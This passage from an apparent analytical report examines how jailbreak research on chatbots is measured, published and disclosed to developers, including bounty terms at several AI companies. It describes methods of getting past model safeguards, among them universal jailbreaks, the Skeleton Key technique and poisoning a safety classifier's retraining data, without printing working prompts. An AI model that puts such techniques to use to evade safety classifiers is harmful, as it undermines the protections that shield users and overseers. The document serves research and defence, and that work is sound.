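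A researcher can't avoid this problem by measuring the judge's error rates on one system and reusing them for the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this approach with two models answering exam questions. On biology questions, the corrected comparison ranked the weaker model higher with high confidence. The correction divides by t − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, so a small value magnifies any errors in the correction. For one of the judges, t − f was 0.38 on one model's biology answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler recommends publishing t − f for each system and treating all estimates with more caution when it is low. Harmfulness is harder to define than a correct exam answer, so jailbreak judges need this check at least as much.

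### Too few tries

A small sample leaves an attack's true success rate uncertain, even if every result is judged correctly. Suppose an attack fails in all 50 of 50 independent tries. An attack with a true success rate of 5.8 percent would still do this 5 percent of the time, because (1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 0.05. As a rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n at this 5 percent threshold. A developer who wants to rule out a rate above 1 percent therefore needs about 300 tries with no successes.

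The tries also have to be independent, and repeated attempts on the same request often aren't. If the same requests tend to fail each time, trying five requests ten times each gives a real sample size closer to five than to 50. A tester who picks five of the 100 requests at random and tries each ten times on system A has a 58 percent chance of missing all ten weak requests. She would then report no successes in 50 tries, and the usual calculation would wrongly rule out the true rate of 10 percent.

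*ADVERSA*'s headline rate of 26.7 percent comes from four jailbreaks in 15 conversations. If the conversations are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 55 percent. Three times, the attacking model refused to write an attack, always in conversations with Gemini, so Gemini looks somewhat more resistant than it was. The rates for the three models would not show this on their own, but Owiredu-Ashley discloses it and warns against comparing Gemini's rate directly with the others.

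### How harmful were the answers?

A success rate counts every success equally. A model that gives vague advice on 60 percent of requests scores far worse than one that gives complete, accurate instructions for something dangerous on 2 percent, although most people would worry more about the second.

Some test requests aren't harmful at all. Chu and colleagues found that jailbreaks were especially successful at getting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with political activities that OpenAI prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests behind this result with OpenAI's policy and judged that complying with one would clearly break it, complying with two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something, so a model might "fail" by answering yes. One supposedly harmful request in another category was for tips on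 using adult dating apps.

Human labels don't necessarily measure harm either. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for willingness to comply, and could mark an answer as harmful even if its instructions would never work. That is reasonable for a study of whether safety training holds, but it means that even the 22 percent doesn't measure danger. Judging danger takes a subject expert, who would also have to consider whether the answer added anything to what an ordinary web search would find.

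Schwinn and colleagues identify another problem with combining different kinds of harm into one total. Some robustness tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but not every developer trains its models to avoid this. A model can therefore get a worse total than another model whose safeguards are no harder to break, because its developer chose not to train it to avoid reproducing such text.

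### The argument over instance-level results

An instance-level result is the record of a single attempt, with its input, output and verdict. Publishing all of these records would let readers check for most of the problems above, but it would also give them a collection of working jailbreaks.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) proposes withholding exact prompts, reusable templates, automation code and detailed attack configurations from the public, because these make an attack much easier to reproduce or adapt. Withholding them also stops developers from training on the test, which is the reason MLCommons gives for hiding the prompts in its chatbot benchmark. Developers would learn how an attack works in general and which safety property failed, but would not see the test items.

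The last rule is sensible for a benchmark that has to stay useful for years but would be unsuitable for a newly discovered jailbreak, because the developer needs working prompts to test a fix. A researcher could send the developer some of the successful prompts and keep the rest to check whether the fix generalises.

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argue against reporting only aggregate results. They want researchers to break results down by features that might affect performance, explain how they combined the results, and release the result for every test instance with information about that instance. They give the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90 percent accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5 percent of darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

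The same thing can easily happen with jailbreaks. If jailbreaks succeed on 10 percent of 1,000 requests to a chatbot, and 100 of those requests are in languages that were rare in its safety training, the success rate could be 82 percent in those languages and 2 percent in the others. A business with customers who speak those languages would badly misjudge its risk from the overall rate.

Instance-level records also help catch faulty test items. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare publishing only a benchmark total to publishing an exam average without evidence that the questions worked. In one widely used benchmark, they found a question that models tended to get wrong if they did well on the rest of the test (a correlation of −0.45), which often means that the question or its answer key is faulty. A harmful request may also be faulty if it appears to succeed mainly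 against models that resist the other requests.

Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4 percent of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They blame page limits, leaderboard culture, and researchers' fear that others will find flaws in their work or publish the next result first. Preventing misuse is a convenient excuse for researchers with these fears, because withholding records also keeps others from finding mistakes, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more.

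The article by Burnell and colleagues allows exceptions for privacy and practical constraints. It doesn't mention misuse, but it appeared three months before Zou and colleagues showed how to produce jailbreaks automatically. Few people would now object to an exception for working jailbreak prompts, but that exception needn't cover everything else. The article asks for results and for information about the test items in separate guidelines, so an author can keep her prompts private and still follow the guideline on results almost completely.

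### Between a total and a transcript

There are several ways to publish more than a total without publishing the attack.

| Form of release | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results by category | Whether a few kinds of request account for the total | Each verdict | Roughly where the model is weak |
| Table of verdicts without any text | All the arithmetic | Whether the verdicts are right | Which requests are worth trying |
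| Redacted transcripts | Some of the verdicts | Anything under the redactions | Perhaps the pretext, if an answer repeats it |
| Private replication | Whether someone independent got the same result | The replicator's care and independence | Nothing, unless the material leaks |
| Cryptographic fingerprint | After the prompt's release, that it is the original | Whether the prompt worked | Nothing |

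Results by category are the easiest to provide, but each category needs enough requests. *ADVERSA* reports a 66.7 percent jailbreak rate for misinformation, but that is two conversations out of three. Comparing categories is risky even with large samples, because nobody has matched their difficulty. As Chouldechova and colleagues warn, a test might contain crude requests about drugs and subtle ones about fraud, so a higher rate for one subject doesn't prove that the model is weaker there.

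Papers rarely publish a table of verdicts, although one would be useful and wouldn't need to include any of the jailbreak's text. It would have one row per attempt, with a number identifying the request, the attempt's place in the sequence, the model version, each judge's score and any human label. Readers could calculate the per-attempt and per-request success rates for any number of tries, compare the judges and look for odd requests. If the requests came from a public benchmark, readers could also group them in ways that the author hadn't considered.

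With transcripts, readers can check the judge's verdicts and disagree with them. Owiredu-Ashley's released logs include the judges' written reasons. Redaction works well for refusals, which contain little to hide, but badly for successful attacks, because removing the dangerous part of an answer also removes the evidence that it was dangerous. Models' answers often restate the premise of the question, so an unedited answer can reveal much of a hidden prompt.

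Private replication can settle questions that a redacted report leaves open. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends keeping the full evidence, including outputs, scoring records, timestamps and the attack material, in a secure store that authorised auditors can access. Auditors can find a misjudged answer in these records, but only a new run of the attack can show that the result wasn't a fluke. On a hosted model, that run has to happen before the developer changes anything.

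A cryptographic fingerprint solves a narrower problem, which is proving later that a prompt is the one used in the study. Cryptographers call it a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties it must have. Nobody can learn the content from the fingerprint, and the person who published it can't later match it to different content. The standard method, which *Verifiable Homomorphic Linear Combinations in Multi-Instance Time-Lock Puzzles* (2024) uses to detect cheating servers, takes three steps:

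1. The researcher adds a long random string to the prompt and keeps both secret.
2. She runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and publishes the code. Finding another text with the same code is practically impossible.
3. When it is safe to reveal the prompt, she releases it with the random string, and anyone can recompute the code and compare.

The random string keeps the fingerprint from revealing the prompt. Without it, an attacker could hash every jailbreak he found online and check for a match. The method takes almost no effort, and it could settle a dispute about who found a jailbreak first or stop an author from quietly substituting a better prompt after critics ask to see the original.

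But a fingerprint doesn't prove that the prompt worked. A dishonest researcher could fingerprint 1,000 prompts and later reveal only the 20 that make her look good. To prevent this, researchers should publish a numbered list with a fingerprint for every attempt, including the failures, so that any gaps are obvious. A researcher could still invent the model's answers. For an open-weight model, other people can check the answers by running the revealed prompt themselves. For a hosted model, they need the developer's logs or a witness. A developer could in principle fingerprint its model too, but *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* pairs that step with a cryptographic proof that an answer came from the fingerprinted model.

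### What an aggregate-only paper should report

An author who publishes no prompts and no transcripts can still give readers enough to interpret her figures. At a minimum, she should report:

- the number of requests, the number of attempts on each and the rule for stopping, with both the per-attempt and the per-request rate
- the rate for plain requests repeated the same number of times
- the model versions, dates and settings, and any attempts that she left out or that never reached the model
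- the exact definition of success, where the requests came from and how many of the answers an expert considered dangerous
- the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate for each model and attack, the number of answers that people labelled to measure them, and the success rate before and after correction
- a confidence interval that takes account of repeated attempts on the same request
- results by category, with the number of requests in each
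- what she has withheld, who has checked it and how a qualified person can ask to see it.

All of this fits on a page or two, and only the human labelling takes much extra work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that readers usually can't repair a badly defined rate afterwards unless the researchers logged each attempt in detail. The researcher should therefore set up the log before the first experiment, even if she doesn't plan to publish it.

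## Must an attack paper come with a defence?

Some researchers want anyone who publishes an attack to publish a defence too, because people who run a chatbot can learn about the danger from a well-reported success rate but aren't protected by it. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, call it imperative for authors to explain how others could misuse their work and to provide workable defences for the most vulnerable cases.

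People who ask for a defence may have any of these in mind:

- The developer fixes the problem before the paper appears. OpenAI and Google did this in 2024, when researchers worked out how to recover part of a hosted model's parameters.
- The researcher releases a filter or detector that other people can install. This mainly helps businesses that run open-weight models.
- The researcher supplies examples of the attack, so that others can train or test a safeguard. *DARWIN* (2026) covers both halves in one paper, with a program that generates jailbreaks and a safeguard that learns from them.
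- The researcher tells defenders what to change, such as which requests to screen or what to look for in their logs.
- The researcher lists the risks that remain, so that users can allow for them.

Attack examples are risky to publish and also scarce. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) observes that most jailbreak research contributes a new attack, but few papers release a set of test prompts for it. Developers then rely on older, general tests that don't cover the new attack.

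### A jailbreak published with advice

In June 2024, Russinovich (2024), the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, announced a new jailbreak in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, and Microsoft combined several kinds of defence against it. The jailbreak had worked on seven models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

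Microsoft shared the research with the affected companies before publication so that they could decide what to do about their own products. It had also sent other vendors its technical findings on an earlier jailbreak so that they could check whether they were affected. This time it also updated the software behind its Copilot assistants and used an input filter to block the attack on models it hosts for customers.

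Microsoft advised customers who build their own systems to screen the model's inputs and outputs, write standing instructions for the model to resist attempts to undermine its rules, and run a separate AI system to watch for abuse. It also added the jailbreak to PyRIT, its open-source tool for testing AI models, which let customers check whether their protection worked, though anyone else could download the tool too.

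The announcement is a good model of whom to tell and what to offer, but it gives no date for Microsoft's notice to the other companies. Microsoft ran its tests in April and May and published on June 26, so no company can have had a full 90 days' notice. It had also briefly mentioned the jailbreak, under another name, at its Build developer conference that spring, and the post doesn't make clear whether the other companies knew by then.

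Microsoft also did not publish success rates with and without its recommended protections, so a reader could follow all four pieces of advice and still not know how much safer the system had become. Customers had particular reason to want these figures because several of the protections are Microsoft products.

### Training a safeguard on a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured what a defence could achieve. They started from the assumption that no safeguard will stop every jailbreak, and asked how quickly a developer could block a new one after seeing it work. Their method has three steps:

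1. The developer spots a successful jailbreak, usually by checking the model's answers afterwards.
2. A language model writes many variants of it, aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation.
3. The developer uses the variants, along with ordinary harmless requests, to update the system's defences.

They tried five ways of doing the last step on three chat models, each with a safety classifier in front of it. They attacked these with six existing jailbreak methods, including the one Microsoft had announced five months earlier. Each jailbreak method also had a modified version that was not used to train the defences, to imitate an attacker who adjusts a jailbreak after the developer blocks it.

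Retraining the classifier on 1,000 variants generated from one example of each method worked best. It reduced the average attack success rate by 99.6 percent for the original methods and 93.6 percent for the modified ones. If a method had succeeded 480 times in 1,000 attempts, it would now succeed about twice, and its modified version about 31 times. When the researchers repeated the one example instead of generating variants, the average success rate across both tests was 12 percent, compared with about 1.3 percent with the variants.

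The classifier also rejected only slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues suspect that this result makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is, because the harmless requests in the test came from the same collection as those in the training data.

These results are impressive for a defence that needs so little material, but the modified attacks were fixed in advance. Nobody who knew how the classifier had been retrained tried to attack it, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker might find ways to exploit the method. They also point out that a developer has to notice a jailbreak before responding to it, which is too late if a single answer could cause serious harm. The method is better suited to misuse that requires a long series of answers.

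Anthropic included rapid response in its plans for protecting its products. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. Attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to address, because they would require a new kind of defence. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes another safeguard in production, which was updated six times as new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmful request appeared.

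Safeguards need regular updates because they go out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. It missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. In their main comparison, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 percent to 0.3 percent, with 0.1 percent of harmless requests wrongly blocked. The detector was retrained on its own labels, so nobody had to label new examples after the first month.

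This approach depends on jailbreaks changing gradually. Piet and colleagues found that a completely new kind of jailbreak could defeat it. Their data consisted of jailbreaks written by people who, they assumed, weren't trying to evade the detector. Attackers who were trying to evade a fixed detector would probably make it fail sooner. A filter released with a paper therefore probably needs someone to maintain it, but most authors move on to their next paper.

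Retraining carries its own risk, because attackers can corrupt the safeguard by getting doctored jailbreaks into the retraining data, as Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison*. By corrupting 1 percent of the data, the researchers could make a classifier block every harmless request of a chosen kind or, in other tests, miss up to 96 percent of harmful requests.

Huang and colleagues' paper is also a good example of how to publish a partial defence. They tested a filter that screens incoming jailbreaks, and it missed about 10 percent of the doctored ones. They then had a model hardened against prompt injection write the variants, which cut the classifier's false alarms on legal questions from 98 percent to zero. But the hardened model was Meta SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had already defeated with stronger attacks. Huang and colleagues say so, and they describe their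 own attack as a lower bound on what attackers could do.

They also notified those they thought the problem might directly affect and got approval to publish. In their disclosure statement, they promise to stop short of "an operational recipe", but the first page links to the code, so the statement is less convincing about the level of detail.

### Should reviewers insist on a defence?

The researcher who found an attack already has working examples and a fair idea of why they work, so she can test a defence with less work than someone who starts from the finished paper. Defenders could use the help because they are already busy handling incidents and keeping systems running, as Lent and colleagues point out. Requiring a defence would also make authors think about protection early in a project.

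Happe and Cito (2026) argue in *Recognition Without Mitigation* that conferences should press authors to say not just who could be harmed, but also what concrete steps prevent the harm and how much of it they accept.

One objection is that a hurried defence may fail and mislead people who rely on it. The long record of broken defences makes this a serious worry. Peng and colleagues mention a leading jailbreak defence that people broke within hours of its release. An author who needs a defence to satisfy reviewers has little reason to test it hard, and the easiest one to build blocks only her own attack. Established filters can fail too. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a widely used safety classifier caught 72 percent of plainly worded harmful requests and did much worse on jailbreaks it hadn't seen in training.

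Filters also inconvenience honest users. Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day. With the error rates that Piet and colleagues achieved by weekly retraining, a filter would stop 997 of the jailbreaks and block 1,000 harmless requests. A cruder filter that misjudged 1 percent of harmless requests would block 10,000. An author working alone usually has no real traffic on which to measure how many harmless requests a filter would block.

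Advice and a list of remaining risks largely avoid the problem, because neither claims to stop the attack. An author who releases a filter should say exactly which attacks she tested it against and whether any were adaptive. If she shares her test examples, other researchers may find failures she missed.

Another objection is that attack and defence need different skills, and often different access. Anyone with an account can find a jailbreak in a hosted chatbot, but only the developer can change the chatbot. An outsider can help most by privately sending the developer examples of the attacks. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that one example of each attack method may be enough for the developer to start on a fix.

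The attack and the defence don't have to appear in the same paper either. Microsoft published its jailbreak in June 2024, and Peng and colleagues used it to test a defence in November. If Microsoft had needed to invent that defence first, its customers would have waited another five months for the warning.

Waiting for a fix can also keep a finding from being published, because a developer who dislikes the publicity can keep asking for more time, and some weaknesses have no good fix. Lent and colleagues give the example of a model trained on illegal images, whose provider has to choose between expensive retraining and accepting the risk. Users need to know about the problem either way. Lent and colleagues also borrow a thought experiment in which the manufacturer of a vulnerable medical implant has gone out of business, so nobody will repair it and researchers can only decide whether to tell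 people about the danger.

Authors can meet this objection by setting a deadline and listing the risks that remain open. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected company 60 to 90 days before publication. If no fix arrives in that time, the author can publish anyway and say plainly that the weakness remains, without pretending that a weak filter has solved it.

Requiring a defence would be perverse for attacks that hide protesters from police cameras, because the author would have to help the police counter the attack before a conference would accept her paper.

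Reviewers could reasonably require every attack paper to list the remaining risks and, if the attack works on a hosted product, require that examples be sent privately to the developer. Neither requirement takes much time or a new skill. A new defence should earn the author credit if it survives proper testing, but requiring one would mostly produce more defences that other researchers would then break.

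### What the conferences ask for

Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six computer-security conferences. In the table, "conditional" covers rules that apply only in some circumstances and steps that a conference encourages but does not require. A dash means they found no such rule.

| Conference | Titled ethics section | Analysis of who is affected | Benefits and harms | Mitigations | Possible misuse | Telling the vendor |
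|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | – | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional |
| EuroS&P | – | – | Required | – | – | – |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | – | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional |
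| AsiaCCS | – | – | – | – | – | – |

All six reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, but EuroS&P and AsiaCCS explain what they expect in only a sentence or two, so they could reject a paper for breaking an unwritten rule.

USENIX asks the most of authors, who have to carry out a stakeholder analysis, working out whom the research could affect and how. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) says conferences introduced such requirements because researchers and reviewers often found the ethical discussion in security papers inadequate. For accepted 2026 papers, USENIX requires an appendix of up to one page with this analysis, or a justification for approaching the ethics differently. A year earlier, it told authors to think thoroughly about ethics but didn't require them to follow its guidelines precisely.

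The table shows mitigations as a requirement at USENIX, but authors can meet it without having a defence. As Happe and Cito read the rules, authors must list their mitigations or, if they offer none, the risks they have left unmitigated. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, which appear to repeat USENIX's own wording, give a slightly stricter version, in which authors must describe both the harms they have mitigated and those they haven't, and explain why they decided to do the research and to publish it.

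Asking for both is better, because otherwise an author with one small mitigation could leave out everything it doesn't cover. On either reading, though, even the most demanding of the six conferences accepts an honest account of an unsolved problem.

The main machine-learning and language conferences didn't require a defence either under their 2025 rules. NeurIPS required authors to complete a checklist, but its guidance mentioned publishing defences along with attacks only as an example of how to reduce harm. ICML required a statement about the work's wider impact, and the 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues still has one. ICLR encouraged an ethics statement but didn't require it. ACL, the leading conference on language processing, required a section on limitations and a checklist that asked whether the authors had discussed the risks of their work. Many jailbreak papers appear at these conferences,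 and a paragraph of discussion could satisfy the rules.

### What authors actually do

Lent and colleagues checked how well security papers in natural language processing follow the norms of computer security. They searched an archive of peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 and read 80 of them, looking first in the sections where authors usually discuss ethics and then searching the full text for related keywords. They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the papers, and no statement in any of the 80 that the authors had carried out coordinated disclosure.

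In their appendix, Lent and colleagues labelled 44 papers as attacks, 30 as defences and six as both. Six of the 50 papers with an attack, or 12 percent, therefore also presented a defence as a main contribution. The share with any defence is probably higher, because they labelled papers from the title and abstract alone and would have missed a defence that appeared only later in the paper.

According to the appendix, code was also available for 32 of the 44 attack papers (73 percent) but only 15 of the 30 defence papers (50 percent). Some of the others linked to a page that was empty or no longer existed. A rule that let authors merely describe a defence would therefore be of limited use, since the people who need the defence would have to rebuild it themselves.

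Defence papers were less likely than attack papers to discuss ethics. Eighteen of the 30 defence papers had no ethical discussion, compared with 21 of the 44 attack papers. Some authors thought that nobody could misuse a defence, but one group warned that attackers might study theirs to get around it.

The complete absence of coordinated disclosure is less serious than it looks, because many of the papers attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, which have no vendor to tell. Others attacked BERT, an old language model from Google. Lent and colleagues argue that researchers should still report flaws in BERT to Google because people continue to use it, but a report was unlikely to produce a fix. They also found no disclosure statements in the papers on newer commercial models, and those omissions are much harder to excuse.

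Their search terms covered altered inputs, poisoned training data and the recovery of private data, but not jailbreaks. The audit also left out papers available only as preprints, such as the one by Zou and colleagues, who did warn developers. Some authors may also have told a company without mentioning it in the paper. The audit is good evidence that this research community had no habit of reporting disclosure, but it can't show how often jailbreak researchers contact developers.

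Happe and Cito reviewed related papers on AI agents that break into computer systems with little or no human help. These agents mostly attack ordinary software, not other AI models, so the results apply only loosely to adversarial-robustness research. The researchers found 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 by searching a database and following citations, and scored each on eleven criteria drawn from conference rules and an older ethics report. Happe did the scoring, two AI models repeated it, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

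In 57 percent of the papers, the authors recognised that someone could misuse their agent. Only 15 percent reported a concrete mitigation, which could be telling a vendor, restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. The figure rises to a third if general security advice is included. By contrast, 91 percent described how they had kept the agent from causing damage during their experiments.

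The low figure for mitigation depends partly on how one counts the 43 percent of papers whose authors didn't say whether they would release their code. If all of them were keeping it private to prevent misuse, and general advice also counts, the share of papers with some countermeasure rises to 70 percent. The first assumption is very generous, since researchers often keep code private for other reasons. But expecting specialised advice from everyone may be too strict. Only one paper reported a new vulnerability, and the rest mostly automated known attacks, against which ordinary security measures are sensible advice.

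In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards so that it would help with an attack, but none of the papers mentioned reporting this to the model's developer. This was already true of the two earliest papers in the collection, one of which Happe and Cito wrote themselves. Researchers seem to regard a jailbreak as a routine step in building the agent, so it doesn't occur to them that they have found a flaw in someone's product.

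Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, and most would have failed them. Only 37 percent had the titled ethics section that USENIX and IEEE S&P now require. Future papers should do better on this requirement, because adding a section is easy. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will lead to more mitigation, since authors can satisfy most of them by describing the danger. They suggest asking authors directly how they will limit access to their code and what defenders should do. They also want researchers to report a bypassed safeguard to the model's developer, as they would report a software flaw to its vendor.

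## Where can a researcher report an attack, and on what terms?

Reporting a jailbreak, which bypasses a model's safeguards, is harder than reporting a software flaw because most AI companies built their reporting channels for software and exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak often has nowhere safe to report it. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in several companies' models. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release. FAR.AI could benefit if companies relied more on outside testers, though Gleave is also criticising companies it works with. Their account of the companies' terms mostly matches the companies' own pages, but it gives Anthropic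 too little credit.

### Five companies and one jailbreak

A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak that makes several companies' chatbots answer dangerous questions about biology can earn the largest reward from OpenAI. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its temporary bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top payment to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The version that opened in April, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, required a single prompt that got answers to all five of OpenAI's test questions without triggering its moderation. Its NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

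If OpenAI turns a researcher down, she has few good ways to report a jailbreak to the company. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden instructions that hijack another person's AI agent at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix. To seek that exception, she would have to submit the jailbreak before learning whether it qualified.

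In its 2024 rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounties, OpenAI explained that safety problems in models are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The company pays much more for bugs that can be fixed directly. An exceptional software flaw can now earn over three times the top reward for a biology jailbreak, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

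Anthropic has more routes, including its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. As of May 2026, people could apply at any time, and those Anthropic accepted had to sign an NDA and got free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the same safety classifiers as the public version. Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish the data they submit.

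Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside these bounties has no safe way to take a biology jailbreak directly to a developer. But in January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form for such jailbreaks, with no mention of an NDA. Anthropic's software bounty rules, updated in May, exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. These routes are much better than nothing, but they are less useful than they could be because neither comes with clear terms for publishing a jailbreak.

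If the jailbreak had produced help with hacking instead, the researcher would have had a much better way to report it. In mid-2026, after the US government intervened over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the company opened a programme for jailbreaks that get past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. Anthropic could justify keeping a weapon recipe secret on the grounds that a leak does permanent damage, but that doesn't explain why a researcher can't announce that she found a way past the safeguards.

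### Why Google won't pay for jailbreaks

Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks on its AI products, and an internal panel sets the rewards. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the attacks that qualify, such as changing a victim's account or stealing a model's parameters. Jailbreaks don't qualify, and Google asks people to report them with the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that the buttons capture the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem.

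Google had already given three other reasons in Brown and Jaycox (2024), *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*:

- A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, so its impact is hard to assess.
- Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are really the same one.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and stopping all of them may be impossible.

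The second reason is a real obstacle to paying bounties. The first leaves out the main danger, which is that someone who gets weapon instructions in his own session may use them on other people. Even if all three reasons are right, they only justify not paying for reports. Google could still read and answer them.

Google has also argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' rapid-response experiments support this, at least for attackers who don't know how the developer has retrained its classifier. Google may be right that no quick fix will stop every jailbreak, but that doesn't justify delaying a fix for a jailbreak it already knows about.

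Barton-Cooper and Gleave could mark an answer as unsafe with Google's feedback buttons, but they got no acknowledgement and no way to track their report. A separate form for illegal content carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither channel let them describe the jailbreak itself, so Google might see one bad answer and never learn that the same method works on hundreds of other questions.

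Reports really can be hard to reproduce, though. Brown and Jaycox describe clear reports, some with video, that Google's staff couldn't reproduce. Closely related models may respond differently, and a prompt might work only once in a hundred tries. A dedicated form could collect the technical details automatically and include a question about how the jailbreak works, which would address both sides' complaints.

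Google is much more generous about publication than about what it counts as in scope. It asks for reasonable notice but doesn't try to control what people disclose. Brown and Jaycox sum this up as "we buy bugs, not silence". In 2024 they also planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks.

### An unanswered email

Meta accepts bounty reports about its language models if they show a privacy or security problem, such as a way to extract training data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that it explicitly excludes jailbreaks.

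SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, but it gives a separate email address for reporting them. The company promises in *Trust & Safety* to take every report seriously. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to the address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

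One unanswered email isn't enough to judge how the company treats reports in general, and its staff may have fixed the problem without telling him. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether it is safe to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from replying, since a record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they have no evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence.

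The main routes for a jailbreak compare as follows.

| Route | Who can use it | Can she publish? | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | The NDA covers all findings | $50,000 |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Only with consent, even after a fix | $35,000 |
| Anthropic's biology form | Anyone | No terms stated | None stated |
| Anthropic's hacking programme | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing the timing | None |
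| Google's feedback buttons | Any user | Yes, with reasonable notice | None |
| SpaceXAI's email address | Anyone | Unclear | None stated |

The developer also decides how serious the jailbreak is. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the grading rules for their biology bounties private, and Anthropic's published draft severity scale covers only hacking. FAR.AI has personal contacts at many of these companies, yet Gleave reports that the companies dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee to act. A company that advertises how well its safeguards withstand outside testing has a reason to give a successful jailbreak a low severity rating.

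A researcher can also report an attack to 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla that lists models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. Rewards range from $500 to $15,000, according to 0DIN's *Program Scope*. The programme accepts jailbreaks as well as attacks on AI applications. Each model has its own exclusions. For example, 0DIN won't pay for a jailbreak of Cohere's Command R that only produces information about illegal drugs.

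Smaller companies often give researchers even less guidance. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44 percent of vendors didn't mention AI in their disclosure policies, and these were often companies that build applications on generative models. Another 39 percent either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. Only 16 percent specified which AI problems were in or out of scope. These vendors can still refuse jailbreak reports, as Google does, but researchers can find that out before writing one.

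### Can the researcher get into trouble?

Looking for jailbreaks usually means asking a model for things that the developer's usage rules prohibit. Companies often offer security researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to ban or sue people who break such rules in good faith. The promise may not cover jailbreak research if the company's security programme excludes jailbreaks.

Anthropic promises in its software bounty rules not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules and act in good faith. Anthropic alone decides who has done so, and the promise doesn't mention account bans. It is also unclear whether someone who emails a jailbreak to the address in the same document gets any protection, which Anthropic could clarify by adding a sentence.

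Google's rules against misusing its generative AI have an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Brown and Jaycox told security researchers that this exception allows them to report problems through the feedback buttons. This helps, but a researcher still depends on whoever reviews her account to recognise the work as science.

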